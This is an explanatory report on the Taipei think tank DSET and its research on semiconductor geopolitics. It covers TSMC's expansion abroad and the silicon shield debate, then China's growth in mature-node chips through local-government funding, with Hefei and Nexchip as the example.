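# DSET's research on semiconductor supply chains and the geopolitics of TSMC

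## What DSET is and the chip industry it studies

The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET) is a think tank in Taipei. Taiwan's government founded it in 2023 and funds it through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level science policy body. DSET studies how new technologies affect democracy and national security, and much of its work concerns semiconductors. The central company in that work is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips that other companies design. DSET's economic security researchers have taken positions in three disputes. The first is whether TSMC's new factories abroad weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking. The second is how other countries should respond to China's growth in older types of chips.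 The third concerns export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or know-how to named countries or firms.

### Origins, funding and the tie to the state

DSET came out of the planning for a Science and Technology White Paper, for which Taiwan's science minister commissioned a task force in 2022. The task force picked seven fields of research as crucial. *How Can Science and Technology Policy Study Contribute to Better Democracy*, an article in the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, lists them: semiconductors and quantum technology, space and low-orbit satellites, information security, artificial intelligence, dual-use technology (goods with civilian and military uses), precision medicine, and net-zero technology. Unlike its predecessors, this White Paper stressed that research shapes and responds to geopolitics, national security, economic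 growth and social change. DSET's mission is to study those connections and recommend policy.

The NSTC launched the institute on 2 October 2023. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, described it in *National-level research institute on democracy, technology launched* (2023) as the country's first national-level, interdisciplinary institute for assessing how emerging technologies affect democracy. Shereikis (2026), in *C4ADS Announces New Partnership*, says the council wanted to respond to the spread of digital authoritarianism, the use of digital tools to monitor and control people. C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit and state-linked networks, announced a formal partnership with DSET in October 2026.

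Journalists and DSET describe its tie to the state differently. Focus Taiwan called the institute "government-run" in *Taiwan government think tank urges US cooperation on semiconductors* (2025) and "government-funded" a year later in *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026). DSET calls itself a "national think tank" that the NSTC sponsors. "Government-funded" fits best, at least for DSET's beginnings. A grant record, National Taiwan Ocean University's *Research Center for Technology, Democracy and Society( I )*, lists the NSTC as the funder of a project to build up the centre. The principal investigator was Tu Wen-ling, DSET's director in early 2024, and the record assigns the project to a unit of National Chengchi University. Professors who hold a council grant are further from the government than civil servants are, but still fairly close to it, and DSET's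 statement of its vision and tasks does not claim editorial independence.

The council also has a stake in chips, since it oversees the science parks where TSMC has most of its Taiwanese factories. DSET's positions are often close to the government's. In July 2025 DSET urged Washington to cooperate with Taiwan against China instead of putting tariffs on Taiwanese chips, a measure Taiwan was hoping to avoid, as Taipei Times (2025) noted. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026), President Lai Ching-te says the chip industry strengthens Taiwan's international ties and makes supply chains more diversified and resilient. DSET similarly calls for cooperation among democracies.

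DSET's agreement with the government does not prove that it takes instructions from it, and DSET has also published findings the government probably did not welcome. Its drone report of September 2026 found that stable demand from foreign governments had yet to appear, and that key upstream materials still came from China despite the official push for non-Chinese supply chains. But that report does not cover TSMC, where far more money and diplomacy are at stake. It is sensible to check DSET's chip recommendations against Taiwan's commercial interest, and to give extra weight to its arguments that go against that interest.

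### The chip researchers and what they publish

Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang leads both the institute and its chip research. According to SEMICON Europa's *Jeremy Chang*, a chip trade fair profile, he earned a law doctorate at Kyoto University, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, and worked on controls over sensitive technology at Japan's Science and Technology Agency. He joined DSET in late 2023 as head of the Economic Security Group, formerly DSET-SEMI, and became chief executive in September 2024. Institut Montaigne's *Jeremy Chih-Chen Chang* lists him as director of economic security research as well.

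China Observers' *Min-Yen Chiang* lists Chiang Min-yen as DSET's deputy director for economic security. Chiang has been with DSET since its first months, and DSET's *Agenda* for a March 2024 forum already names Chiang and Chang as research fellows. Ho Ming-yen, a non-resident fellow, spoke for the institute alongside Chang in the 2025 tariff dispute. Chris Tseng is also a non-resident fellow. Small Wars Journal's *Chris Tseng* describes Tseng as a doctoral candidate in sociology at the University of California, Irvine, who studies semiconductors, global value chains and export controls. Lin Hung-Ta also works on the chip research.

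Law and sociology are useful backgrounds for studying regulation and how states organise industries, but less useful for estimating how many wafers a factory can produce. DSET has relied on TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, for production figures.

Economic security is only one of DSET's programmes. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Drone Industry Take Off* (2026) quotes a fellow from DSET's national security team, and DSET's reports of April and September 2026 are about drones. *Taiwan pushes for role in non-China drone supply chains*, by Chang, Yang and Chao, cites the April reports for a rise in Taiwan's exports of finished drones to Europe from 2,574 in 2024 to 107,433 in 2025.

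On chips, the main publications and events are these, by kind and then by date:

- Report, 2025: *Great Siege: The PRC's Comprehensive Strategy to Dominate Foundational Chips*, on how Beijing uses subsidies and long-term planning to gain ground in older chips.
- Report, 2025: *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom*, on how the United States and its allies could respond.
- Essay, 14 November 2025: Chang's contribution to *China Trends* 24, a publication of the French think tank Institut Montaigne, on Chinese industrial policy in semiconductors.
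- Press comment, 21 July 2025: Chang and Ho's case against American tariffs on Taiwanese chips, drawing on both reports.
- Press comment, 29 August 2026: a researcher's advice that Taiwan review the entities Washington put on its export control list before 2022 and not adopt every American listing automatically, in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), which carried a DSET graphic.
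- Forum, 22 March 2024: a Taiwan-Japan-Korea meeting on chip supply chains and economic security, the first of its kind according to DSET's *Event Introduce*.
- Forum, 25 March 2025: a public discussion of US-Taiwan chip cooperation with Chris Miller, author of the book *Chip War*, covered by techsoda, in *Chris Miller in Taiwan*.

Within six months of its launch, the institute had access to senior figures from government and the chip industry. At the 2024 forum, NSTC minister Wu Tsung-tsong gave an opening address, and Konrad Young, a former research and development director at TSMC, was one of the two keynote speakers.

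### How a chip gets made

To design a chip, engineers describe its circuit in code. Specialised software then turns the code into a layout, which maps the transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) and the wires between them. A large AI processor has more than a hundred billion transistors.

Fabrication turns the layout into silicon in a factory called a fab. The fab works on wafers, polished silicon discs that in modern plants are usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project one layer of the pattern onto it, and etch away the unwanted material. Other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers over about three months, and on the most advanced chips each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres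 (millionths of a millimetre). Small errors ruin chips, so the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, decides whether a fab makes money. Engineers can spend years raising the yield of a new process to a good level, which is a large part of why even a well-funded government cannot quickly create an equivalent of TSMC.

Packaging comes next. A plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each one on a base that carries power and signals, seals it and tests it. Packaging used to be the cheap, labour-intensive part of the business, but that is no longer true for AI chips.

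Companies differ in how many of these stages they keep in house. An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Texas Instruments, designs, makes and packages its own chips. A foundry makes chips that other companies design. TSMC has been a foundry since it was founded in 1987, and its customers include "fabless" companies such as Nvidia and Apple, which design chips but own no fabs. Some firms do both, such as Intel, which makes its own processors and now sells foundry services too.

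A ranking of foundries leaves out the chips that IDMs make for themselves, so Taiwan, which specialises in foundry work, looks bigger in it than in a count of all chips. DSET's account of China also depends on the distinction between foundries and IDMs, since its "pseudo-IDM model" refers to separate Chinese firms that the state coordinates as if they were one IDM.

### Advanced and mature nodes

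A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a number of nanometres. The number once matched a physical dimension on the chip and is now closer to a brand name, but a smaller number still means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. TrendForce counts nodes of 16/14 nanometres and below as advanced. Around that point, most foundries switched from flat transistors to ones with a raised fin, which leak less current. Mature nodes, also called legacy or foundational nodes, are usually 28 nanometres and above.

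"Mature" chips are still in use and still being improved. The Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West* lists electric vehicles, smart grids, missiles, satellites and radar among their uses, and cites DSET, among others, as support for the claim that these uses have sustained innovation in chip architecture, power efficiency and materials. A car needs many chips to control motors, sense pressure or regulate voltage, and few of them would gain anything from a 3-nanometre process.

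Taiwan's position differs a good deal between the two groups. In April 2026, DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) put the island's share of the world's most advanced chips at over 90%. That category is narrower than TrendForce's, which covers everything from 16/14 nanometres down. Taiwan's share of the broader category is surely smaller, because Samsung, Intel and China's largest foundry, SMIC, all make chips at 14 nanometres or below. DW also put Taiwan's share of global semiconductor output in 2025 at nearly two-thirds. That figure cannot be right for all chips, because South Korean and American companies make most of the world's memory, but it is much more plausible as a share of foundry work.

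Taiwan's lead in mature nodes was already narrower in 2023 and may be gone by now. According to Focus Taiwan, *Great Siege* cites TrendForce data that gave Taiwan 43% of the market that year and China 34%, with a forecast of 36% for Taiwan and 47% for China in 2027. Linear interpolation puts Taiwan at about 38% and China at about 44% in 2026, though these estimates rest on a forecast rather than on actual production data.

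### Why AI compute depends on TSMC

AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators but have no fabs to make them. TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to DW. One reason is that TSMC can make very large chips on its newest nodes at yields its rivals have struggled to match. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less electricity for each calculation. The other reason is packaging. An accelerator's processor sits right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that it spends less time waiting for data. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, joins it to the processor through a layer with far finer wiring than a circuit board. SEMI,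 the industry's trade association, describes HBM as a former standard component that has become strategic because AI systems depend on moving data quickly. Speakers at a Taiwan-Japan forum said more broadly that AI is moving competition beyond smaller transistors towards packaging, materials and the integration of whole systems (Focus Taiwan, *AI shifts semiconductor competition toward system integration*, 2026).

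A shortage at either stage holds up the finished accelerator, and customers cannot easily switch foundries. Designers fit a chip to one foundry's process, so moving to Samsung or Intel means redoing much of the physical design and then raising the yield again. China is not a ready substitute for the most advanced chips either. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (August 2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put the country about five years behind the leaders in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips, which process data rather than just store it. A long stoppage in Taiwan would therefore cut off most of the world's new AI compute, and the silicon shield argument starts from that dependence.

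## Do TSMC's foreign factories weaken Taiwan's silicon shield?

The silicon shield is the idea that China holds back from attacking Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese chips. It also holds that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too, and that the prospect of American intervention deters Beijing. Domino Theory, an online magazine, treats these two claims separately and traces the idea to a 2000 op-ed by the journalist Craig Addison. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised it in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

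The first claim was stronger in 2000, when Chinese technology firms needed Taiwanese help and TSMC wanted to expand in China. American export controls now keep most of TSMC's advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and Beijing is spending heavily to replace the rest. Taiwan still supplied about 36% of China's imported chips when Domino Theory's article appeared in 2024, so a war would hurt Chinese industry. But the experts in the article generally thought the claim was out of date. Mark Liu said publicly, while he was TSMC's chairman, that chips would neither cause nor prevent an invasion.

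A fab in Arizona has little effect on what China can buy, but it could considerably change what the United States needs from Taiwan. The dispute over TSMC's expansion is therefore mostly about American dependence on Taiwan.

### The fabs in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC has repeatedly raised its planned American investment, from $12 billion in May 2020 to more than $65 billion in April 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025, when it added three fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei added $100 billion for more fabs at 2 nanometres and below, bringing the total to $265 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei announced another $100 billion in Phoenix on 4 December, for a potential total of $365 billion, according to Stimson's Fox Business report, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*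 (2026). The latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still give $265 billion (EconoTimes, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*, 2026), and TSMC has published no spending schedule for the new money. The $265 billion has no firm timetable either; when an analyst asked for one in July, Wei said it would depend on the market.

The $265 billion plan comes to ten fabs and two packaging plants, but much less is running. The first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that TSMC had finished building the second and planned to start 3-nanometre production there in the second half of 2027. The third is due to make 2-nanometre chips before the end of the decade. TSMC has also filed for a $22.6 billion campus in Texas, but Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips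 until 2031*, gives a 2031 start date.

In Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC owns 73% of a joint venture called JASM, with Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority partners. Its first fab makes mature chips. Under a plan that Japan's economy ministry approved in October 2026, that fab will drop 12- to 16-nanometre production and make 45,000 wafers a month at 22 to 28 nanometres. The second fab, still under construction, will make more advanced chips than originally planned. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the approval, says TSMC had planned 48,000 wafers a month there, mostly at 6 to 12 nanometres, and will now make 6,000 a month at 3 nanometres from December 2028. Japan originally set aside ¥732 billion for the second fab, and the fab's final size depends on how much more the government pays.

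The Dresden fab belongs to ESMC, in which TSMC holds 70% and Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. Germany is paying about €5 billion of the more than €10 billion cost. ESMC will make older chips for cars and industrial equipment, and TSMC has said that how fast it ramps up will depend on customer demand, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The fab is useful to European carmakers but has almost no bearing on the supply of AI chips. Only Arizona and the second Kumamoto fab matter for that supply, and 6,000 wafers a month is small next to the 100,000 or more from each "Gigafab" cluster that TSMC intends to build in Arizona.

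TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. Wei said in July that the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs there over the next several years. One of the latest additions is a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

### What Washington paid and what it asked for

The CHIPS Act helped start the Arizona project but cannot explain its present size. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and offered up to $5 billion in loans. The grants equal about 10% of the $65 billion plan they were meant to support, and 2.5% of the $265 billion plan. The department pays them as TSMC reaches construction and production milestones. TSMC can also claim a tax credit for building chip plants, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of qualifying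 investment. TSMC received 98.56% less in government subsidies in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to New Kerala's *TSMC’s Japan Unit Swings to Profit in Q1, Boosting Global Expansion* (2026).

President Trump dismissed the act as giving money away and preferred tariffs. Before the March 2025 announcement, he threatened duties of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips. Wei and President Lai Ching-te both denied that pressure from Trump had caused the new investment, and Wei credited customer demand. But Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, told Li (2025), in *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan*, that TSMC would not have raised its investment without Trump. Both explanations are probably partly right. Since then, demand for AI chips has kept growing, and there are more reasons to make them in America.

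In the US-Taiwan trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit. Firms that build enough in the United States can avoid Section 232 tariffs, which Washington imposes on national security grounds. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sets out these terms and the Trump administration's goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of his term.

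Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had gone further in September 2025, proposing that Taiwan and the United States split chip production 50-50. Taiwan rejected the proposal, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sees nearly 40% jump in its net profit* (2025). In February 2026, it called moving 40% of its chip capacity to America impossible. People in this debate often confuse 40% of Taiwan's capacity with 40% of American demand, which is a different quantity. Taiwan's government has a formal say in the matter. TSMC needed its approval to invest another $20 billion in the Arizona subsidiary and received it in July 2026, according to Han's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (2026).

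### DSET's case for building abroad

In March 2025, DSET's Chiang Min-yen defended the expansion to Li as a "necessary adjustment" to the geopolitics of technology, though "not entirely the most economically rational choice". He said that moving the most advanced technology abroad was not feasible, because Taiwan would have moved on to newer technology by the time American fabs caught up. TSMC's current schedule supports this. It plans volume production of A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, in 2028, about three years before the Texas campus would begin 2-nanometre-class production.

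Chiang argues this more fully in *Restraining China's Chip Rise, Partnering with Taiwan for Global Stability*, an essay published by China Observers. He expects Taiwanese firms that build near American and European customers to understand those customers better, match capacity to demand, recruit from the strongest research universities, and improve their management. He also argues that closer industrial ties draw Taiwan into the core of the democratic alliance, which helps deter China. This strategic benefit is the point in dispute. The business benefits are plausible for TSMC, whose largest customers are American, though Chiang does not measure them.

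Chiang responds to fears that Taiwan will lose its industry by writing that over 80% of TSMC's capacity "is still expected to remain" in Taiwan in 2035. He does not say who expects this, or whether the figure covers every node or only the advanced ones. He made the forecast when TSMC's American plan was $165 billion, and it needs redoing because the plan has since grown by at least $100 billion.

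Even if the forecast is correct, it may be the wrong figure to track. The company and figures in the table are invented, and the figures are in thousands of wafers a month.

| Invented example | Taiwan | Abroad | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, older nodes | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Year 1, newest nodes | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| **Year 1, all nodes** | **90** | **10** | **90%** |
| Year 10, older nodes | 135 | 15 | 90% |
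| Year 10, newest nodes | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| **Year 10, all nodes** | **160** | **40** | **80%** |

Taiwan keeps 80% of this company's total capacity and makes more of the newest chips than before, but its share of those chips halves. This happens because most of the company's capacity is in older nodes and the foreign fabs concentrate on new ones.

TSMC's expansion leans the same way, though probably less sharply. All of its Arizona capacity is at 4 nanometres or below. In April 2025 Wei told investors that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once the $165 billion plan was complete. In January 2026 management spoke of having a significant share of 2-nanometre capacity in the United States, with Taiwan still the main base, according to StatementDog's summary of the fourth-quarter investor call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The second forecast in Chiang's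 essay, which deserves more attention than the first, is that Taiwan's share of the world's advanced capacity will fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030. That would leave Taiwan well ahead of any other country, but with a clearly smaller lead.

### The case that the shield is eroding

Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang, accused Lai of letting a foreign government weaken the shield and warned that the island's high-tech industry could be hollowed out. Hmaidi argued that the Arizona investment is meant to keep American companies supplied with high-end chips if China blockades Taiwan. This could weaken deterrence even without making the United States self-sufficient, if losing Taiwan's fabs would harm the country less than before. A president would then have less reason to risk war with a nuclear power over Taiwan.

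The shield could hold even if Taiwan's share of chip production falls, because the harm to America from losing Taiwan also depends on how many chips it would lose. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026, mostly because of AI. If demand keeps growing at close to that rate, the United States could depend on more Taiwanese chips in 2030 than it does today, even with several fabs in Arizona. The Stimson Center similarly expects the AI boom to tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's, though it concedes that Washington's forceful approach to moving production has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States.

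In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Roger Liu, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, treats the shield as a changeable mixture of leverage and vulnerability. He cites an American estimate that Taiwan has only about 21% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, so its importance rests on its dominance in the most advanced chips. Taipei sees this concentration as protection, while Washington sees it as a single point of failure. Some studies estimate that a major disruption would raise American logic-chip prices by more than half. A government that takes such numbers seriously has as much reason to build fabs elsewhere as to defend Taiwan, and building fabs costs less than a war. If Liu is right, Taiwan could not have kept its full leverage simply by refusing to expand abroad, since Washington would have tried to reduce its dependence through Samsung, Intel or anyone else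 who could make the chips.

### The case that there was never a shield

Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, argues in the Taipei Times that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 because of its location, long before the island made important chips. He says the United States supported Taiwan even when it was a dictatorship. He adds that talk of a shield makes Taiwan look like a blackmailer and ties its survival to a technological lead that may not last.

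His history is oversimplified. In January 1950 President Truman said the United States would give no military aid to Chinese forces on Taiwan, and he reversed course only when the Korean War began that June. But the main point still holds, because Washington helped defend Taiwan in the crises of the 1950s and sent aircraft carriers in 1996 for reasons other than chips. If Taiwan's location is what protects it, TSMC can build factories anywhere without making Taiwan less safe.

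The argument shows that the United States can have sufficient reasons to defend Taiwan without chips, but chips could still strengthen the case for doing so. China's forces are far stronger than they were in 1958 or 1996, so American intervention would now risk much heavier losses, and an additional reason might determine whether the United States intervenes.

### The case that the CHIPS Act harms Taiwan

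Three Taiwanese experts made an economic case against the subsidies in 2024: Burn Lin, a former research vice-president of TSMC; Chintay Shih, who once led the state research institute from which TSMC emerged; and Chang-Tai Hsieh, an economist at the University of Chicago. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Former VP Burn Lin and Others Discuss How the US Chip* (2024) summarises their argument. They pointed to TSMC's older plant in Washington state, where costs stayed 50% above Taiwan's after 25 years, despite identical training and equipment. They said American workers are good at designing chips but lack the skills to manufacture them, so the Arizona plant would keep struggling. TSMC might then lose its focus on innovation, invest less in Taiwan, and eventually lose its lead, which would hurt its mostly American customers. They thought Washington would do better to commit to defending Taiwan and support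 new capacity in places like Japan, which already had skilled manufacturing workers.

The results so far go against most of this. TSMC is investing heavily in Taiwan, and its capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. Arizona earned NT$36.07 billion in the first half of 2026, while Kumamoto, which the three expected to do well, earned about NT$1.7 billion. The comparison favors Arizona because it makes chips for the AI boom, while Kumamoto makes cheaper ones. But Lin, Shih and Hsieh were right that costs would stay higher. TSMC (2025) told its investors the same, and in July 2026 it still expected its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. With a gross margin of 67.7%, TSMC can easily afford this, but it would be much harder to afford in a long slump in demand for AI chips.

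### DSET's forums and the idea of limited redundancy

DSET has held two forums on this debate in Taipei. The first, with Chris Miller in March 2025, took place about three weeks after TSMC announced the $165 billion total and dealt with Trump's second term, according to techsoda. The second, held with SEMI on 3 September 2026, was on trusted supply chains and included a panel moderated by Jeremy Chang.

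Among the panellists, Glenn Tiffert of Stanford's Hoover Institution spoke most directly to the dispute. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas* (2026) reports that he wants allies to keep specialising, with just enough spare capacity to get through a war, a disaster or some other disruption, rather than decouple fully and each try to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. Consumers would pay more, and he thinks they should regard the extra cost as insurance. China is not the only risk. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto in July 2026, though JASM has since resumed normal production. Another panellist, Emiko Higashi, who advises Japan's economy ministry on industrial policy, warned that subsidies alone cannot make a chip project viable.

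Tiffert argued that spreading production need not weaken Taiwan, and said in support that the Arizona fabs were profitable and had yields comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC's interim report confirms the profit, which was NT$36.07 billion in the first half of 2026, the most of any of its foreign sites, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). That was only about 2.4% of the company's net profit, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* (2026). The profits are also recent and uneven. Arizona made NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, down from NT$4.2 billion the quarter before, as TrendForce (2025) reported, and depreciation will rise as more fabs open.

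The evidence for the claim about yields is weaker. TSMC does not publish yields for each site. Wei told investors in January 2025 that Arizona's were comparable to Taiwan's, but gave no figure. High profits are consistent with his statement but don't prove it, because customers short of AI chips will pay enough to cover a somewhat worse yield. Tiffert is probably right, but the main evidence is TSMC's own word. His evidence also concerns whether expansion is good for TSMC, which could prosper even as Taiwan loses leverage.

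Wu Jieh-min, a sociologist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, responds to that worry with a proposal he calls "Silicon Shield 2.0". His position is close to Chiang's, but the Taipei Times identifies him only by his academy post, so his proposal should not be attributed to DSET. Wu wants Taiwan to treat TSMC's foreign fabs as an extension of Taiwanese influence and use them to enter international security arrangements, because the support Taiwan has now is mostly bilateral and informal. He accepts that dependence on Taiwan's chips could also tempt Beijing to seize the fabs in Taiwan, and that China might attack for unrelated reasons. In a later account in the Taipei Times, he adds that a disruption could hurt the United States and its allies more than China.

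Wu says the shield's real power comes from the catastrophic consequences of losing Taiwan's chips, and he also says foreign fabs make the supply chain more resilient. These claims are in tension, because a more resilient supply chain makes the loss less catastrophic. Tiffert's insurance has the same problem, since someone with good fire insurance has a little less reason to prevent a fire. As a middle position, Arizona could make enough chips for the military and essential services while the rest of the American economy still suffered badly from a war over Taiwan. In these accounts, neither Wu nor Tiffert estimates how much capacity that would take.

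### Does deterrence depend on where the chips are made?

The effect on deterrence depends on why American leaders would defend Taiwan. If they would do so mainly to protect their supply of chips, each new fab in Arizona weakens deterrence somewhat. If they would do so because of Taiwan's location, their alliance with Japan or their credibility, the fabs matter little, and the goodwill they create may even help. Chiang's forecast counts wafers, so it can't be used to determine which motive would lead a president to defend Taiwan.

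Arms sales are one imperfect indicator of American support for Taiwan. Domino Theory counted at least 41 notifications to Congress of new arms sales to Taiwan between 2017, when talks about an Arizona fab began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the decade before. This is inconsistent with the idea that Washington started to lose interest as soon as TSMC agreed to build there. But relations between the United States and China got much worse in the same years, which could explain the whole increase, and the Arizona site wasn't mass-producing chips for almost all of that time. A fairer test starts in 2027, when the second fab is due to open. The Kuomintang's warning would be much more credible if American support weakened as output grew and officials began to cite domestic supply as a reason for doing less.

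A more useful figure for this dispute than TSMC's total capacity in 2035 would be the share of American demand for advanced chips that fabs outside Taiwan could meet during a six-month stoppage, broken down by node and including packaging. In 2024 Kristy Hsu, of Taiwan's Chung-hua Institution for Economic Research, put Arizona's future output at under 5% of American demand, but the plan then had only three fabs. At 5% the United States would be nearly as exposed as before, while at the 40% Washington wants, erosion of the silicon shield would be a serious worry. DSET already works with TrendForce's capacity data and could publish such an estimate.

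Evidence from the Chinese side would be even more useful, but it is harder to get. Deterrence depends on whether Chinese leaders think chips would bring the United States into a war. Their public statements are a poor guide to this, since Beijing has a strong incentive to say that nothing would stop it.

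## China's growth in mature-node chips and DSET's proposed response

The silicon shield depends on advanced chips, which China still struggles to make. In his China Observers essay, Chiang calls China's growth in mature-node chips a more immediate threat to Taiwan's industry. He says these older chips account for over 95% of semiconductor applications. American export controls do little to slow this growth, because older processes rely much less on American technology.

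DSET made this case in its two 2025 reports. Chang, Lin Hung-Ta and colleagues published *The Great Siege* in April. Ho's *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom*, published in July, covers how competition between local governments built up China's chip capacity. Press reports quote the recommendations, and Ho and Chang explain their reasoning in separate essays. Ho wrote *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2025) for a University of California institute two months before the DSET report. Chang's essay, published that November in *Semiconductors*, by Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), describes a "second China shock". The first came after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and flooded the world with cheap manufactured goods. Chang thinks the second will come from more sophisticated products, including chips, electric cars, batteries and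 solar panels.

### How local rivalry produces national champions

Chang and Ho describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. Beijing sets national goals. Since 2014 it has also run a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, whose investments show local governments which sectors and firms it favours.
2. Provinces and cities compete to build complete supply chains of their own. Local officials have a personal stake in this, since their superiors judge them on local economic performance.
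3. Local governments invest as shareholders. They set up funds, often run by professional venture capital firms, that buy stakes in promising companies. They also provide land, help recruit engineers, find customers and sometimes push out competitors.
4. Several cities build the same kind of fab. Prices fall, weak firms fail, and the survivors learn to produce more cheaply.
5. Beijing concentrates money on the survivors and merges or coordinates them.

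Chang cites Ho's report for the finding that local governments are the main source of funding for Chinese firms, ahead of the Big Fund, which gets most of the attention abroad. Chang says the Big Fund encouraged local governments to invest more. Ho adds that China subsidises products that use chips as well as the chips. Cheaper electric cars and drones create demand for chips, which then justifies building more fabs.

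The fifth step leads to the pseudo-IDM model, in which the state coordinates separate national champions as if they were one company. Chang's main evidence is the third phase of the Big Fund, which started in 2024 with $47.5 billion. He says it sharply reduced the role of local governments and concentrated money on fewer firms, such as the foundries SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip and the memory maker YMTC. Beijing also plans to merge about 200 chip-tool makers into about ten.

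There is less evidence for this last step than for the others. Chang wrote in November 2025 that Hua Hong was merging with SMIC, but TrendForce still ranked them separately in the first quarter of 2026, in third and sixth place, according to a Nikkei story republished by iFeng (2026). An American Affairs article (2026) describes chip firms working with ministries in Beijing and with key local governments, such as Shenzhen and Shanghai. This supports the idea of state coordination but also suggests that the strongest local governments still have a large role.

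### Hefei and Nexchip

In 2015 the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip agreed with the eastern Chinese city of Hefei to set up a foundry there, Nexchip, hoping for better access to the Chinese market. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Nexchip is now one of Powerchip's biggest rivals and offers steep discounts. Beijing's push for local sourcing also forced Powerchip to give up a lucrative business making chips for Chinese flat panels.

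Hefei invested on both sides of that market. City-controlled entities hold minority stakes in Nexchip and in the display panel maker BOE, according to KrASIA's *Hefei's CXMT jackpot fuels China local governments' tech bets*. The city has leveraged more than 220 billion yuan of state capital across all its favoured industries, Cao reports in *How China's 'Hefei model' spawned a chipmaker's multibillion-dollar IPO plan*.

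The investment has made Nexchip a serious competitor. In the first quarter of 2026, it passed Taiwan's Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS) to become the world's eighth-largest foundry, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nexchip breaks into foundry top eight after AI demand lifts market* (2026). Nexchip started building a 35.5 billion yuan fourth phase in Hefei that January, according to TrendForce's *China Foundry Push Accelerates with Nexchip RMB 35.5B Phase IV* (2026). With the third phase of the Big Fund, Nexchip went from a city project to one of the firms Beijing favours, though Hefei has kept its stake.

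There is less evidence that weak firms are being weeded out. CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou, has persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning its chips cost more to make than they sell for. It still plans to raise more money through a stock market listing, as Wang (2026) reports in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push*. One firm does not refute DSET's account, but if many like it survive, the duplicated capacity could remain for years.

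### Does Beijing want the overcapacity?

DSET's researchers disagree about whether China's overcapacity is deliberate. Chiang describes China's growth as strategic encirclement by a state-directed campaign. Ho calls it misguided to think Beijing is deliberately flooding world markets, and points out that central officials have repeatedly warned against overcapacity and price wars. Chang writes that the Chinese model's one purpose is to dominate global supply chains, but that the central government does not necessarily want the overcapacity that model produces. Mathieu Duchâtel, who wrote the introduction to the volume containing Chang's essay, goes further than Chang and calls overcapacity "intentional inefficiency".

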